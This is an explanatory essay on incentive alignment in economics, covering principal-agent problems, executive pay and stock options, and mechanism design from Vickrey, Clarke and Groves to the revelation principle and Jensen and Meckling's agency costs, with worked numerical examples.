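# Aligning interests: the language of incentives in mechanism design, executive pay and AI

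## What does it mean to align someone's interests with yours?

In economics, aligning interests means arranging rules or payments so that a self-interested person does best by doing what somebody else wants. The most familiar setting is the large company, which shareholders own and executives run. Companies commonly justify paying executives in stock by saying that it aligns the executives' interests with the shareholders'. People who build and study AI systems have since adopted the word "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to do what its designers or users intend, and some have also borrowed from the economics. The idea of aligning interests draws on two bodies of theory, mechanism design and agency theory, which economists developed mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s, and on a worry about hired managers that is two centuries older.

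### A shop and its manager

A woman who owns a shop hires a man to run it. She is the principal, who delegates the work, and he is the agent, who acts for her. She wants profit. He wants money too, but also an easy afternoon and his evenings at home.

She comes in once a week and looks at the accounts. She cannot tell whether he spent Tuesday chasing a late supplier or reading the newspaper in the back room. Economists call behaviour that the principal cannot observe hidden action, and the resulting problem moral hazard. He also has private information, meaning things he knows and she does not, such as which goods customers keep asking for and how much trade the street could support. As the Bahraini research centre Derasat explained in *An Economist Explains the Work of This Year's Winners* (2016), the usual model of a principal and an agent allows for both, since the agent may hide how hard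 he is working and how well qualified he was in the first place.

Suppose the manager has three options in an average week. He can coast. He can work hard at stock and service, which he would want $100 to put up with. Or he can slash prices, which fills the shop but ruins the margin, and he would want about $20 for the trouble of changing the labels. The last three columns show his pay minus the amount he would want for the trouble.

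| The manager's choice | Takings | Profit before his pay | Flat wage of $600 | Commission of 6% on takings | 25% share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | $10,000 | $2,000 | $600 | $600 | $500 |
| Work hard | $12,000 | $2,600 | $500 | $620 | $550 |
| Slash prices | $14,000 | $1,500 | $580 | $820 | $355 |

On a flat wage, he makes little effort and the owner keeps $1,400. The commission motivates him to slash prices, so he collects $840 and leaves her $660, less than she keeps under the flat wage. Only the profit share makes hard work his best choice. She then keeps $1,950, and he accepts the arrangement as long as he has no better offer elsewhere. Their incentives are aligned under the profit share because the best choice for him, the agent, is also the choice that she, the principal, wants.

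The figures have to be averages. If hard work brought in exactly $2,600 every week, she could tell from the accounts how hard he had worked and pay him for it. But rain and roadworks also affect revenue, so he may have a poor week despite working hard or a good week without any effort.

### Changing what pays, and changing what he wants

The profit share has changed only what the manager gets from each course of action. It has not made him care about the shop. He still wants money and an easy life, and if the owner goes back to a flat wage, he will soon be coasting again.

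She could instead have looked for a manager who takes pride in a well-run shop, or spent years training one until he cared about it as she does. His own desires would then lead him to do what the pay leads him to do in the table. The economics of incentives starts from the case where the manager doesn't already care in this way. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' guide to that year's Nobel prize in economics, points out that if an employee always acted in both parties' best interest, the employer would need no incentives and would do best to offer a fixed salary. The employer can usually bear risk more easily than the employee, so there would be no reason to make the employee's income depend on the weather.

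People say "our interests are aligned" in both situations, but the difference matters to the owner. Pay motivates a manager only toward whatever it depends on. A share of this year's profit gives him no reason to be patient with a customer whose loyalty will bring in profit after he has left, whereas a manager who wanted the shop to flourish would be patient anyway. However, the owner can write a contract this afternoon and check that she has kept to it, and she has no comparable way to give a manager a motive or confirm that he has it.

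### Two theories

Mechanism design is the study of rules for groups of people who each know something that the others do not. Leonid Hurwicz began it in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. A mechanism in Hurwicz's sense is a game in which participants send messages, such as bids or reports, and a rule fixed in advance turns every possible set of messages into an outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. If the piano is worth $400 to her and $500 to him, a sale at any price in between would leave both better off, but neither knows the other's figure. If the rule is that Erika names one price and Peter takes it or leaves it, she has good reason to ask for more than $400, since at exactly $400 she gains nothing. But if she guesses too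 high and asks for $550, Peter will refuse, and $100 of possible gain is lost. A designer looks for rules that keep such losses as small as possible, given that people will use what they know to their own advantage. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if each person's best message is the truth.

Agency theory studies how a principal, such as an owner, should pay and monitor an agent who acts on her behalf. It is part of contract theory, which Li and Kolotilin (2016), in *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize*, describe broadly as the study of agreements, including informal ones, that motivate people with conflicting interests. The Royal Swedish Academy traces the difficulty to two conditions that must hold together: the parties' interests conflict, and the principal cannot perfectly observe what the agent does. The same is true of car insurance. If drivers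 were just as careful with insurance as without it, or if the insurer could see every careless act, a policy could cover accidents in full. Neither is true, so insurers leave part of the loss with the driver. An employer who ties pay to results does something similar, with a similar drawback, because the employee then bears risk he can do little about. In the late 1970s, economists found exact answers to how closely pay should depend on results.

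Mechanism design and agency theory overlap a good deal. A contract is a set of rules, and a shop manager has both hidden actions and private information. Roughly speaking, mechanism design developed to study private information, and agency theory to study hidden actions.

### Other people's money

Adam Smith described the problem long before there was a theory of it. He observed that the shareholders of a joint stock company leave the business to a few directors, who are "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own". He did not expect directors to watch over that money as partners in a private firm watch over theirs, so he concluded that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail to some degree. Ma and Shleifer (2025) open their history of the subject, *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, with this passage. Like most writers, they date it to 1776, the year of *The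 Wealth of Nations*, but Smith added it in the third edition, which came out at the end of 1784. Edwin Cannan identified the whole section on trading companies as new to that edition in his *Editor's Introduction*.

In the same section, Smith also argued that directors of joint stock companies had a reason to be careful. He compared them with directors of "regulated" companies, whose members each traded with their own capital under common rules. A director of a regulated company had his private trade to think of, and might even gain if the general trade declined and left him fewer competitors. A joint stock director had no such rival business, and his income rose and fell with the company's, so Smith expected him to look after its forts and garrisons more carefully. Smith also thought that a joint stock company with few owners and a modest capital, like the Hudson's Bay Company, could be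 nearly as vigilant as a partnership. He had therefore already made both parts of the later argument, that managers neglect what is not theirs and that they take more care when their own fortunes depend on it.

By the 1920s American companies had grown so large that the second half barely applied. The economist Gardiner Means reported in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) that the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad at the end of 1929 held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent. Shareholders who could not attend the annual meeting either did not vote or signed their votes over to a committee that the management had chosen, so managers could in practice pick their own successors.

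Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle drew the consequences a year later in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They asked how far the self-interest of those in control "may run parallel" to the interests of the owners. In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means (1932) answered that it hardly does so at all if the people in control want personal profit, and that a large shareholding does not cure this. In their example, a group that owns 60 per cent of a company sells it some property and makes a million dollars at the company's expense. As shareholders, the group bears $600,000 of the loss, but it still comes out $400,000 ahead at the expense of the other shareholders.

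If a manager owns a fraction *s* of the company and diverts an amount *G* to himself, he gains *G* but loses *sG* through his shares, for a net gain of (1 − *s*)*G*. He therefore comes out ahead unless he owns the whole company. A director who owns a tenth of one per cent and diverts $1 million would gain $999,000.

Owning shares does much more to deter other kinds of misconduct. Ma and Shleifer distinguish this sort of diversion, which they call self-dealing or tunnelling, from low effort, perquisites such as needlessly grand offices, and expanding the company for the sake of running something bigger. A manager who spends a dollar of company money on a grander office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, perhaps three. If he owns five per cent of the company, the dollar costs him five cents, so he will do without. But if he pockets the dollar, he gets its full value, so he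 would have to own the whole company before ownership stopped him. Ma and Shleifer use this difference to explain why Berle and Means, who feared theft more than idleness, relied on the law, and why later economists concerned with perquisites, above all Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, could rely more on pay. Their explanation seems right, and it limits what anyone should expect of stock-based pay.

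Berle and Means also considered motives other than money. A manager who craves the prestige of success will serve the owners well, provided that the business world measures success by profit. But professional pride can lead him to act against the owners' interests, for instance by improving the product beyond what customers will pay for. Even an agent who is not greedy at all may want something different from what the principal wants.

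Later events give some support to the idea that motives can restrain managers where pay does not. Cheffins (2015), in *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era*, says that neither boards nor shareholders kept much watch on American executives in the 1950s and 1960s, yet serious misconduct was fairly rare. The typical executive was an "organization man" who put the company's goals above his own, and Cheffins thinks a sense of duty formed in the Depression and the war probably played a part. Berle himself conceded in 1959 that big business had become more honest than it was in 1929. There were exceptions, such as the financier Lowell Birrell, who looted a dozen corporate treasuries and fled to Cuba. Cheffins also points to cautious banks, strong unions, close regulation and weak competition, which limited what executives could do regardless of their motives, so it is hard to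 say how much of the good behaviour came from character.

### Shares, bonuses and options

A company that prefers to change an executive's payoffs has three main tools besides salary. The simplest is the share, a piece of ownership whose price rises and falls with what investors think the company is worth. An executive who receives 10,000 shares at $50 holds $500,000. Her shares are worth $700,000 if the price rises to $70 and $300,000 if it drops to $30. Companies often forbid executives to sell for some years, because an executive who sold immediately would have cash whose value no longer depended on the share price.

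A bonus is a payment, usually in cash, for reaching a target over a set period, such as a given level of annual profit. Its effect depends on the measure the board picks, as with the shop manager's commission, and on how the payment varies with that measure. An executive who gets $200,000 for reaching the target and nothing for falling just short has a strong incentive to earn the last few dollars of profit needed to reach it, but very little to earn more after that.

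A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose the strike price is $50. If the share rises to $70, the executive can buy it for $50 and sell it for $70, so the option is worth $20 to her. If the share falls to $30, she has no reason to buy it at $50, so she lets the option lapse and it is worth nothing. In general, an option at expiry is worth the share price minus the strike price, or zero if that difference is negative. Before then, it has some value even with the share at $50 or a little below, because the price may still rise.

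Ten thousand such options would bring her $200,000 at a share price of $70 and nothing at $30. Above the strike price, she gains a dollar per option for every dollar the share price rises, just as a shareholder does per share. Because an option is worth less than a share, the company can give her several options for the cost of one share, which increases her reward for a rising price.

Below the strike price, the executive doesn't share the owners' losses. If the share price falls from $50 to $30, the owners lose $20 a share, and if it falls to $10 they lose $40, but an option with a strike price of $50 is worth nothing either way. Suppose the share price is $50 just before her options expire, and she can take a gamble that is equally likely to move it to $70 or $20. The average outcome is $45, so the owners should want her to refuse, and she would refuse if she held shares. But her options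 are worth nothing if she refuses and an average of $10 each if she gambles.

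## When is a mechanism incentive compatible?

Mechanism design grew out of a dispute among economists in the 1930s and 1940s over whether a planned economy could use its resources as well as a market economy. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that it could not, because the knowledge planners would need is scattered among millions of people. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a socialist state could copy the useful part of a market. A planning office would announce prices, and the managers of state enterprises would respond with the quantities most profitable for them at those prices.

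Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains why neither side could win with the economics of the day. Price theory could show that free markets use resources efficiently under certain conditions, but that did not prove a command economy would do worse. Hayek suggested in 1945 that economists compare institutions by how well they communicate what people know and want, and Hurwicz supplied the mathematics. Under his 1960 definition, a market and a planning office are both mechanisms, since each has a rule for turning people's messages into an outcome. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, describe how he then reversed the usual order of work, starting with the results he wanted and asking whether any mechanism would produce them. Peter Boettke, quoted by the economist Kiesling, sees the programme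 as a test of whether Mises and Hayek were right, and under what conditions they would be wrong.

Hurwicz and others at first mainly studied how much communication and calculation a mechanism requires, and assumed that people would follow its rules. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the theory became widely useful only after 1972, when Hurwicz asked whether people would want to follow the rules. Suppose that a state steelworks is the main buyer of coal. If its manager honestly reports how much coal it would be most profitable to buy at each price, the planning office will set a high price. If he slightly understates these amounts, the office will set a lower price, and he will pay less for every tonne he buys. The office cannot catch him, because an honest manager whose plant needed less coal would send the same reports.

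### The condition

The simplest mechanism asks people directly for their private information. Let *t* stand for what one participant truly knows, *r* for what she reports, and *s* for what all the others report. Write *U*(*r*, *s*; *t*) for her payoff, counting both the outcome and any money she pays or receives. The mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if, for each participant,

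*U*(*t*, *s*; *t*) ≥ *U*(*r*, *s*; *t*) for every *t*, *r* and *s*.

A participant can never do better than to tell the truth, whatever she knows and whatever the others report, so she doesn't have to guess about them. This was Hurwicz's notion of incentive compatibility in 1972.

A weaker condition requires only that honesty be best on average, provided that the others are honest too:

*E*[*U*(*t*, *S*; *t*)] ≥ *E*[*U*(*r*, *S*; *t*)] for every *t* and *r*.

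Here *S* is the others' true information, which she does not know, and *E* is the average over its possible values, weighted by the probabilities she gives them. Economists call such a mechanism Bayesian incentive compatible. Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. A designer can achieve more under this condition, but the result depends on what participants believe about each other.

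Designers usually add a participation constraint, which requires that nobody end up worse off than if they had stayed out. Myerson also extends incentive compatibility to hidden actions, requiring that each person's best choice be to report honestly and then act as the plan recommends. A pay contract has to satisfy an inequality of the same form.

### Why truth is the best bid in a second-price auction

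In 1961, Vickrey had already described a mechanism that meets the stricter condition, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The paper took up Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could use "counterspeculation" to correct a market with too few traders. Lerner had not explained how this would work, and Vickrey wrote that many economists thought the term was empty. In Vickrey's scheme, the agency buys from all the sellers and sells to all the buyers, with payments that give each of them a reason to report supply or demand honestly. But the agency would have to pay sellers more than it collected from buyers, and Vickrey doubted that such a scheme could ever justify the cost to public funds.

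He had a more encouraging result for the sale of a single object. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If she bids $80 instead of $100, this changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100. If that bid is $90, for example, she misses the chance to buy the painting for $90 and gain $10. If she bids $120, this changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120. If that bid is $110, she wins, pays $110 and loses $10. She has no reason to bid anything but $100, because her bid affects whether she wins, while the price she pays if she does depends only on her rivals' bids.

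In the more usual sealed-bid sale, the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who bids her true value never gains anything. Vickrey analyzed a case with *N* bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range starting at zero. Each does best by bidding (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value. With four bidders and a range of $0 to $100, someone with a value of $80 bids $60.

The second-price rule brings in as much on average as the usual sale, because bidders bid more under it. The highest of four such values averages $80, so the usual sale brings in an average of $60, which is also the average of the second-highest value. Either rule can bring in more than the other if bidders know that some of them are likely to value the object more than others. Even then, under the second-price rule the object goes to whoever values it most, and bidders don't need to research their rivals. Charging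 the third-highest bid would spoil this, because bidders would then have a reason to bid above their values.

### Three divisions and one project

In Vickrey's auction, the winner pays an amount equal to what the others lose when she wins, since the second-highest bidder would otherwise have had the painting. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found that a similar principle works for decisions that affect everyone.

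Suppose a company with three divisions is considering a shared warehouse. It would be worth $40 million to Retail and $30 million to Delivery, but would cost Manufacturing $50 million by taking up land it uses. The net benefit is $20 million, so the company should build. However, only the divisions know these figures. If the head office added up what they reported, Retail could claim a gain of $400 million and Manufacturing could claim a loss of $500 million.

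Under the Groves scheme, the head office builds if the reported values add up to more than zero. If it builds, it pays each division the sum of the other two divisions' reported values, or charges the division if that sum is negative. The table shows the results of this scheme and of Clarke's version, in millions of dollars, when every division reports honestly.

| Division | Value of the warehouse | Groves payment | Payoff under Groves | Clarke charge | Payoff under Clarke |
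|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 40 | −20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delivery | 30 | −10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Manufacturing | −50 | 70 | 20 | 0 | −50 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 | −10 |

Under the Groves scheme, each division ends up with 20, the total surplus from the project. Manufacturing could stop the warehouse by claiming a loss of 80, but it would then get nothing instead of 20. If its loss really were 80, the warehouse would be a mistake, and Manufacturing would have no reason to understate the loss. If it reported only 50, it would receive 70, lose 80 and end up 10 worse off.

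The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *v* be a division's true value and *S* the sum of what the others report. The division gets *v* + *S* if the company builds and nothing otherwise, so it wants the warehouse exactly when *v* + *S* is positive. The head office builds when the division's report plus *S* is positive, so the division always gets the decision it wants by reporting *v*. If the others are honest, *v* + *S* is also the surplus for the whole company. The division's interests are then aligned with the company's in an exact sense, because its payoff is the total that the company wants to maximize.

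Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, proved a version of this for a conglomerate whose managers make their own decisions as well as send reports. He showed that if the other managers follow their best strategies, a manager's expected pay differs from the organization's expected payoff only by a constant that the manager cannot affect. A strategy that maximizes the manager's expected pay therefore also maximizes the organization's expected payoff.

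Groves compared his scheme with two familiar ones. In the first, the head pays a wage for the right decision and fires people for the wrong one, so the head has to know what the right decision was. In the second, the head pays each manager a share of total profit and needs to know much less, but one manager's mistakes lower everyone's pay. Under Groves's scheme, a manager's pay depends on what the other managers report but not on how well those managers later run their divisions.

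Like the shop manager's profit share, the payments change only what is profitable to do, and Manufacturing still dislikes the warehouse. The payments are also expensive. The head office collects 30 and hands out 70, so its net cost is 40, twice the surplus.

### Money that the divisions cannot share

The head office can take money back from a division without changing anyone's incentives, as long as the amount does not depend on that division's own report. Groves allowed for a fixed fee, like the price of a franchise. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, had already found a more economical method, which is to work out what would happen if a person reported nothing and charge her for the difference her report makes to everyone else.

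Without Retail, the reports add up to −20 and the company would not build. Retail's report changes the decision and costs the other two divisions a total of 20, so Retail pays 20. By the same reasoning, Delivery pays 10. The company would build even without Manufacturing, so Manufacturing pays nothing, but it also receives nothing for its loss of 50. Manufacturing still does best by reporting honestly. To stop the warehouse, it would have to claim a loss of more than 70, and it would then owe the 70 that the other two would lose.

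The head office now holds 30. If the divisions expect to get this money back in equal shares, they will stop telling the truth. Suppose Retail reports 21 instead of 40. The reports still add up to a positive number, 1, so the company still builds and Retail still pays 20. But Delivery's charge rises from 10 to 29, because the other two reports now add up to −29. This raises the total collected from 30 to 49 and Retail's share from 10 to about 16.3. Manufacturing could gain even more by claiming a loss of 69. If Retail and Manufacturing both misreported in this way, the reports would add up to −18 and the company would not build.

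Throwing the money away would keep everyone honest, but the divisions would lose 10 between them, so they would have been better off without the warehouse. A company's owners can keep the money, but a town deciding whether to build a bridge has no outsider to take it. Clarke suggested that the government estimate the excess and hand out that sum before anyone reports, so that no report could affect it. He also argued that the excess would usually be tiny. He put it at no more than 0.05 per cent of the cost when there are more than ten participants and the charges assigned in advance are off by an average of ten per cent.

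Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance exactly if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average. But as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, some people who know their own values would prefer to stay out, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory.

### The revelation principle

A designer can ask people for their private information outright, or she can let them haggle, vote or bid over several rounds, under countless possible rules. She doesn't have to search through all of these mechanisms, because of the revelation principle. It states that people can reach any equilibrium result of any mechanism by telling the truth in a direct mechanism that is incentive compatible.

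The usual sealed-bid sale shows why. With four bidders, as in Vickrey's case, each does best to bid three quarters of her value. Suppose each bidder instead tells her value to a trustworthy mediator, who bids three quarters of it for her. If she truthfully reports a value of $80, the mediator bids $60, which is her best bid. If she reports $72, the mediator bids $54. She could have bid $54 herself in the original sale, but $60 was the better bid there too, so she gains nothing by understating her value.

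For the general proof, let *m*(*t*) be the message that a person with private information *t* sends in some equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the new mechanism, she reports her information to the mediator, who sends *m*(*r*) for her if she reports *r*. She could have sent *m*(*r*) in the original mechanism, but *m*(*t*) was at least as good for her, so she cannot gain by reporting *r* instead of *t*, which Myerson describes as "lying to himself".

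Allan Gibbard published the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. The principle is especially useful for proving that something is impossible, because if no truthful mechanism can produce a result, no other mechanism can.

The principle does not show that honesty is valuable in itself, since the seller in the example still gets $60 on average and the mediator now shades the bids instead of the bidders. It also does not rule out other equilibria, in which people lie and the result is worse. In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out the conditions under which a designer can make every equilibrium a good one, but his mechanisms are delicate. Each participant has to describe everybody's preferences, and Postlewaite and Schmeidler warn that in a trading economy the slightest deviation by one person can lead to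 very bad outcomes.

### What no mechanism can do

In 1972 Hurwicz also proved a negative result. In a standard exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, no mechanism can at once ensure that honesty is always each person's best strategy, that nobody ends up worse off than without trade, and that the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Like the steelworks manager, a trader whose demand affects the price can gain from dishonesty, in this case by pretending to want less. This is as true of a market as of a planning office, so the theorem did not clearly favour either side of the socialist debate.

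The Groves scheme avoids this result because the head office brings in money from outside, and because a dollar is worth the same to a division whatever the company decides. Many group decisions lack these conditions. Suppose 45 voters favour the first of three candidates, 40 the second and 15 the third. If the 15 prefer the second candidate to the first, they can change the winner by voting for the second instead of their favourite. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only rule under which honesty is always best is to let one person decide. Ledyard, in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, concludes that people may distort what they report and that the group may decide badly as a result.

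Even when honesty only has to be best on average, two people cannot always make a worthwhile deal. Erika and Peter missed a good sale because Erika asked too much for her piano, and a mediator might not have prevented this. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal chances. They should trade unless it is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and sets the price halfway between their answers. A seller with a value of $0 who admits it gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. He does better by lying, because if he claims $80, he loses the sale to a buyer at $20 but gets $90 from a buyer at $100, an average of $45.

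To stop him, the mediator has to make lying no more profitable than honesty. She can set the price at $80 when the reports are $80 and $100, at $20 when they are $0 and $20, and at $50 when they are $0 and $100. In the first two cases, she lets the sale go ahead only with probability *q*. The seller with a value of $0 now expects ½ × 20*q* + ½ × 50 from honesty and ½ × 80*q* from lying. Honesty is at least as good if 10*q* + 25 ≥ 40*q*, so *q* can be no more than 5/6. The same limit applies to a buyer with a value of $100. Among plans that treat buyer and seller alike, this one allows the most trade, but the mediator must block a sixth of the sales in those two cases.

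Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a more general result in 1983 for values that can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. If both people are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no mechanism can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Vickrey's payments would guarantee this, but the seller would receive the buyer's value and the buyer would pay only the seller's, so an outsider would have to contribute the difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

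This problem shrinks as a market gains traders, because each has less influence on the price, but it gets worse as a group grows if a shared project needs everyone's consent. The Royal Swedish Academy cites work by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which the chance of funding such a project falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may be one reason English villages drained their marshes earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

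### Collusion

These conditions all concern one person lying while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, so they don't protect against people who lie together. Suppose Retail and Delivery agree to report 60 each under Clarke's version of the scheme. The company would build even without Retail's report, since 60 − 50 is positive, so Retail pays nothing, and the same goes for Delivery. Together they save 30, although neither could have gained by exaggerating alone. They could do the same if the warehouse were worth only 10 to each of them, and the company would then build it at a net loss of 30.

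Clarke expected side deals to affect only who paid, and thought the gains from them would be too small to bother with in large groups. That is too optimistic if some participants can collude against the rest.

Vickrey worried more about cheating. In a second-price auction, the seller can look at the bids and have an accomplice enter one just below the highest. Vickrey proposed that a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids before the seller saw them. Bribery is harder to prevent. If an employee runs the sale for a government or a large company, he and the winner can pay the second-highest bidder to keep quiet and then set the price at the third-highest bid. Vickrey admitted that this would be a serious disadvantage of his method. It is also an agency problem inside the mechanism, because the rules give the bidders a reason to be honest but not the employee who runs the sale.

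### What the designer must know and enforce

Groves stressed that the head of the conglomerate could pay people correctly without knowing whether their reports were accurate. But the head must still know what decisions are possible, how each division's payoff depends on those decisions and on what its manager has observed, and how likely the various observations are.

A mechanism that makes honesty best only on average also depends on the designer's estimate of what participants believe. Myerson's figure of 5/6 assumes that each trader thinks the other equally likely to have either value. Suppose instead that the seller thinks the buyer has an 80 per cent chance of valuing the item at $100. With *q* at 5/6, a seller whose value is $0 expects about $43 from honesty and about $53 from lying. The mediator would have to lower *q* to 2/3 to keep him honest, which would block a third of those sales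 instead of a sixth.

The reports must also be secret. If the seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported $100, he could claim $80 and expect about $67 instead of $50. Above all, the mediator must keep her word even when that prevents a sale that would benefit both traders. When the seller reports a value of $80 and the buyer $100, she must sometimes forbid the sale, and they must not be able to complete it without her. If traders expected her to relent, the seller with a value of $0 would go back to lying.

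Outside a model, a designer may not be able to list what people can do. Postlewaite and Schmeidler use the drafting of the United States Constitution as an example. The delegates knew that an army funded by voluntary state contributions would fail, but many feared a central government with too much power to tax. Much of their debate was about what would happen under different rules, and they had no game with known moves and payoffs to work from.

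### Who wrote "align"?

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves did not use the word "align" in these papers. Vickrey wrote of an agent who might not be "adequately motivated to serve the interests of his principal". Clarke wrote of inducing people to reveal their true demand. Groves wanted managers to behave "as if they formed a team". He took the idea of a team from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose team members have a common goal and differ only in what they know. Pratt and Zeckhauser say of such teams that "interests are fully shared". Groves wrote "as if" because his managers share no goal and only their pay makes them act like a team.

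A later commentator did use the word "align". When Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson won the Nobel prize in 2007, the editor of the prize's website, Adam Smith (a namesake of the economist), wrote a short summary of their work called *Speed read*. He described mechanism design as the art of producing institutions that "align individual incentives with overall social goals". That describes the Groves scheme well, since each division's payoff is the total surplus, but it fits incentive compatibility in general less well. In Myerson's trading plan both people report honestly, but the seller still wants a high price and the buyer a low one, and a seller with a value of $0 would do just as well by lying.

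## How can a pay contract align a manager with the owners?

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves mostly asked how to get people to reveal what they know. A company's owners also worry about what a manager will do once hired. Two groups of economists took up that problem in the 1970s. Michael Jensen and William Meckling of the University of Rochester studied what changes when a founder sells part of his company. Stephen Ross, James Mirrlees and Bengt Holmström worked out mathematically which contract an owner should offer. Neither group concluded that owners should align a manager's interests with theirs as closely as possible.

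### The founder and the perk

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with a founder who runs a company and owns all of it. Suppose he is thinking of buying a company plane, which would cost the company $100,000 and which he would mostly use at weekends. The plane is worth $40,000 to him. As sole owner he bears the full cost, so he doesn't buy it. If he owned 30 per cent of the shares, he would bear only $30,000 of the cost, so he would buy the plane and come out $10,000 ahead. He gains from buying it whenever he owns less than 40 per cent of the shares, because his part of the cost is then less than $40,000.

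Other perks have different thresholds, so the temptation grows gradually as the founder sells shares. With 95 per cent of the shares, he will spend company money on himself until the last dollar brings him only 95 cents' worth of pleasure. Jensen and Meckling's list of such spending includes office furniture, charitable gifts and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They regard some of it as justified. If the plane were worth $120,000 to a sole owner, he would be right to buy it, even though the company would then be worth less. They thought the main problem was probably that a manager with a small stake stops looking hard for new ventures, because these take effort and he gets little of the profit.

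### Why the founder bears the loss

Suppose the company is worth $10 million without the plane, and the founder wants to sell 70 per cent of it. If the buyers believed he would not buy the plane, they would pay $7 million. He would then buy the plane, and they would lose $70,000.

But the buyers can predict that the founder will get the plane if he keeps only a 30 per cent stake. They therefore expect the company to be worth $9.9 million and pay $6.93 million for their 70 per cent. His remaining shares are worth $2.97 million, so he has $9.9 million in total and bears the whole $100,000 loss. The buyers lose nothing, because they paid a fair price. Even counting his enjoyment of the plane, he is $60,000 worse off than if he could have bound himself to do without it. A mere promise would not help, because once he had the buyers' money he would gain $10,000 by breaking it.

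The result holds for any stake. If the founder keeps a fraction *α* of the shares and the buyers correctly expect the company to be worth *V* after the sale, they pay him (1 − *α*)*V* and his remaining shares are worth *αV*. His total is *V*, so he bears the full amount of any fall in *V*.

He may still want to sell if he has a good enough use for the cash, but some worthwhile projects will not go ahead. Suppose he still owns the whole company and can pay for an expansion only by selling 65 per cent of the shares. The expansion would add $50,000 to his wealth if he did not buy the plane. But with a 35 per cent stake he would buy it, and the share buyers know this, so the plane would again leave him $60,000 worse off. That is more than the expansion would bring, so he keeps the company smaller than it would be if buyers could trust him.

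### Three kinds of agency cost

The founder can do better if an auditor makes sure that the company never buys a plane. Suppose the auditor charges $15,000. The founder then ends up with $9,985,000, compared with the $9,940,000 that his shares, cash and plane were worth to him without an audit. He will therefore invite the buyers to have him audited. It makes no difference who pays the auditor, because buyers who expect to pay will offer that much less for their shares. If the auditor charged more than $60,000, the founder would prefer to keep the plane and accept the lower price.

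Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on assuring the principal that he will behave, for example by paying for an audit himself or by accepting limits on what he may decide alone. Such limits are costly if they also prevent him from making a good deal. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her. If an owner spends $15,000 on audits, her manager spends $5,000 on assurances, and she still loses $10,000 to small perks, the agency costs are $30,000.

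This definition implies that owners should stop adding monitoring once another dollar of it saves less than a dollar of loss, even if some divergence remains. Jensen and Meckling also argue that the remaining costs are inefficient only by comparison with an imaginary world in which monitoring is free. The founder bears these costs, so he has an incentive to keep them low.

That conclusion depends on the founder's position. He chooses how to sell the company, and he gets less for the shares if buyers expect him to act against their interests. The hired head of a large, old company never sold it, so if he finds a new way to spend its money, the loss falls on whoever holds the shares at the time. Jensen and Meckling had not worked out the case of very large companies whose managers own little or no stock, and they called this one of the most serious limitations of their analysis.

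They also said little about pay, mentioning incentive pay as one of several ways to control a manager, alongside audits and budget limits, but assuming throughout that his money wage is fixed. The economist Alex Edmans stressed in ProMarket in 2021 that the paper is about who owns the company and does not analyse executive pay at all. Its readers, including those who later cited it to boards, had to extend the argument to executive pay themselves.

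### Borrowing instead of selling

A founder who borrows money can keep all the shares, so he is no longer tempted by the plane. But debt gives him a different reason to act against his lenders' interests. Suppose his company is certain to be worth $10 million, and he owes lenders $7 million. He can instead take a gamble that makes it worth either $16 million or $2 million with equal chances, an average of $9 million. If he plays safe, he keeps $3 million. If he gambles, he keeps $9 million or nothing, an average of $4.5 million. He gains from the gamble even though it lowers the company's average value, for the same reason as the executive whose options were about to expire.

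Lenders, like share buyers, can foresee this. If they expect him to gamble, they will lend at most $4.5 million against his promise of $7 million. The founder then has $9 million in all instead of $10 million, so he may agree to restrictions on dividends or further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling concluded that a company should choose the mixture of shares and debt that keeps the total agency cost lowest. As Edmans notes, they also suggested that a manager might hold some of the company's debt, which would make him care about the lenders' losses too.

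### How the paper came about

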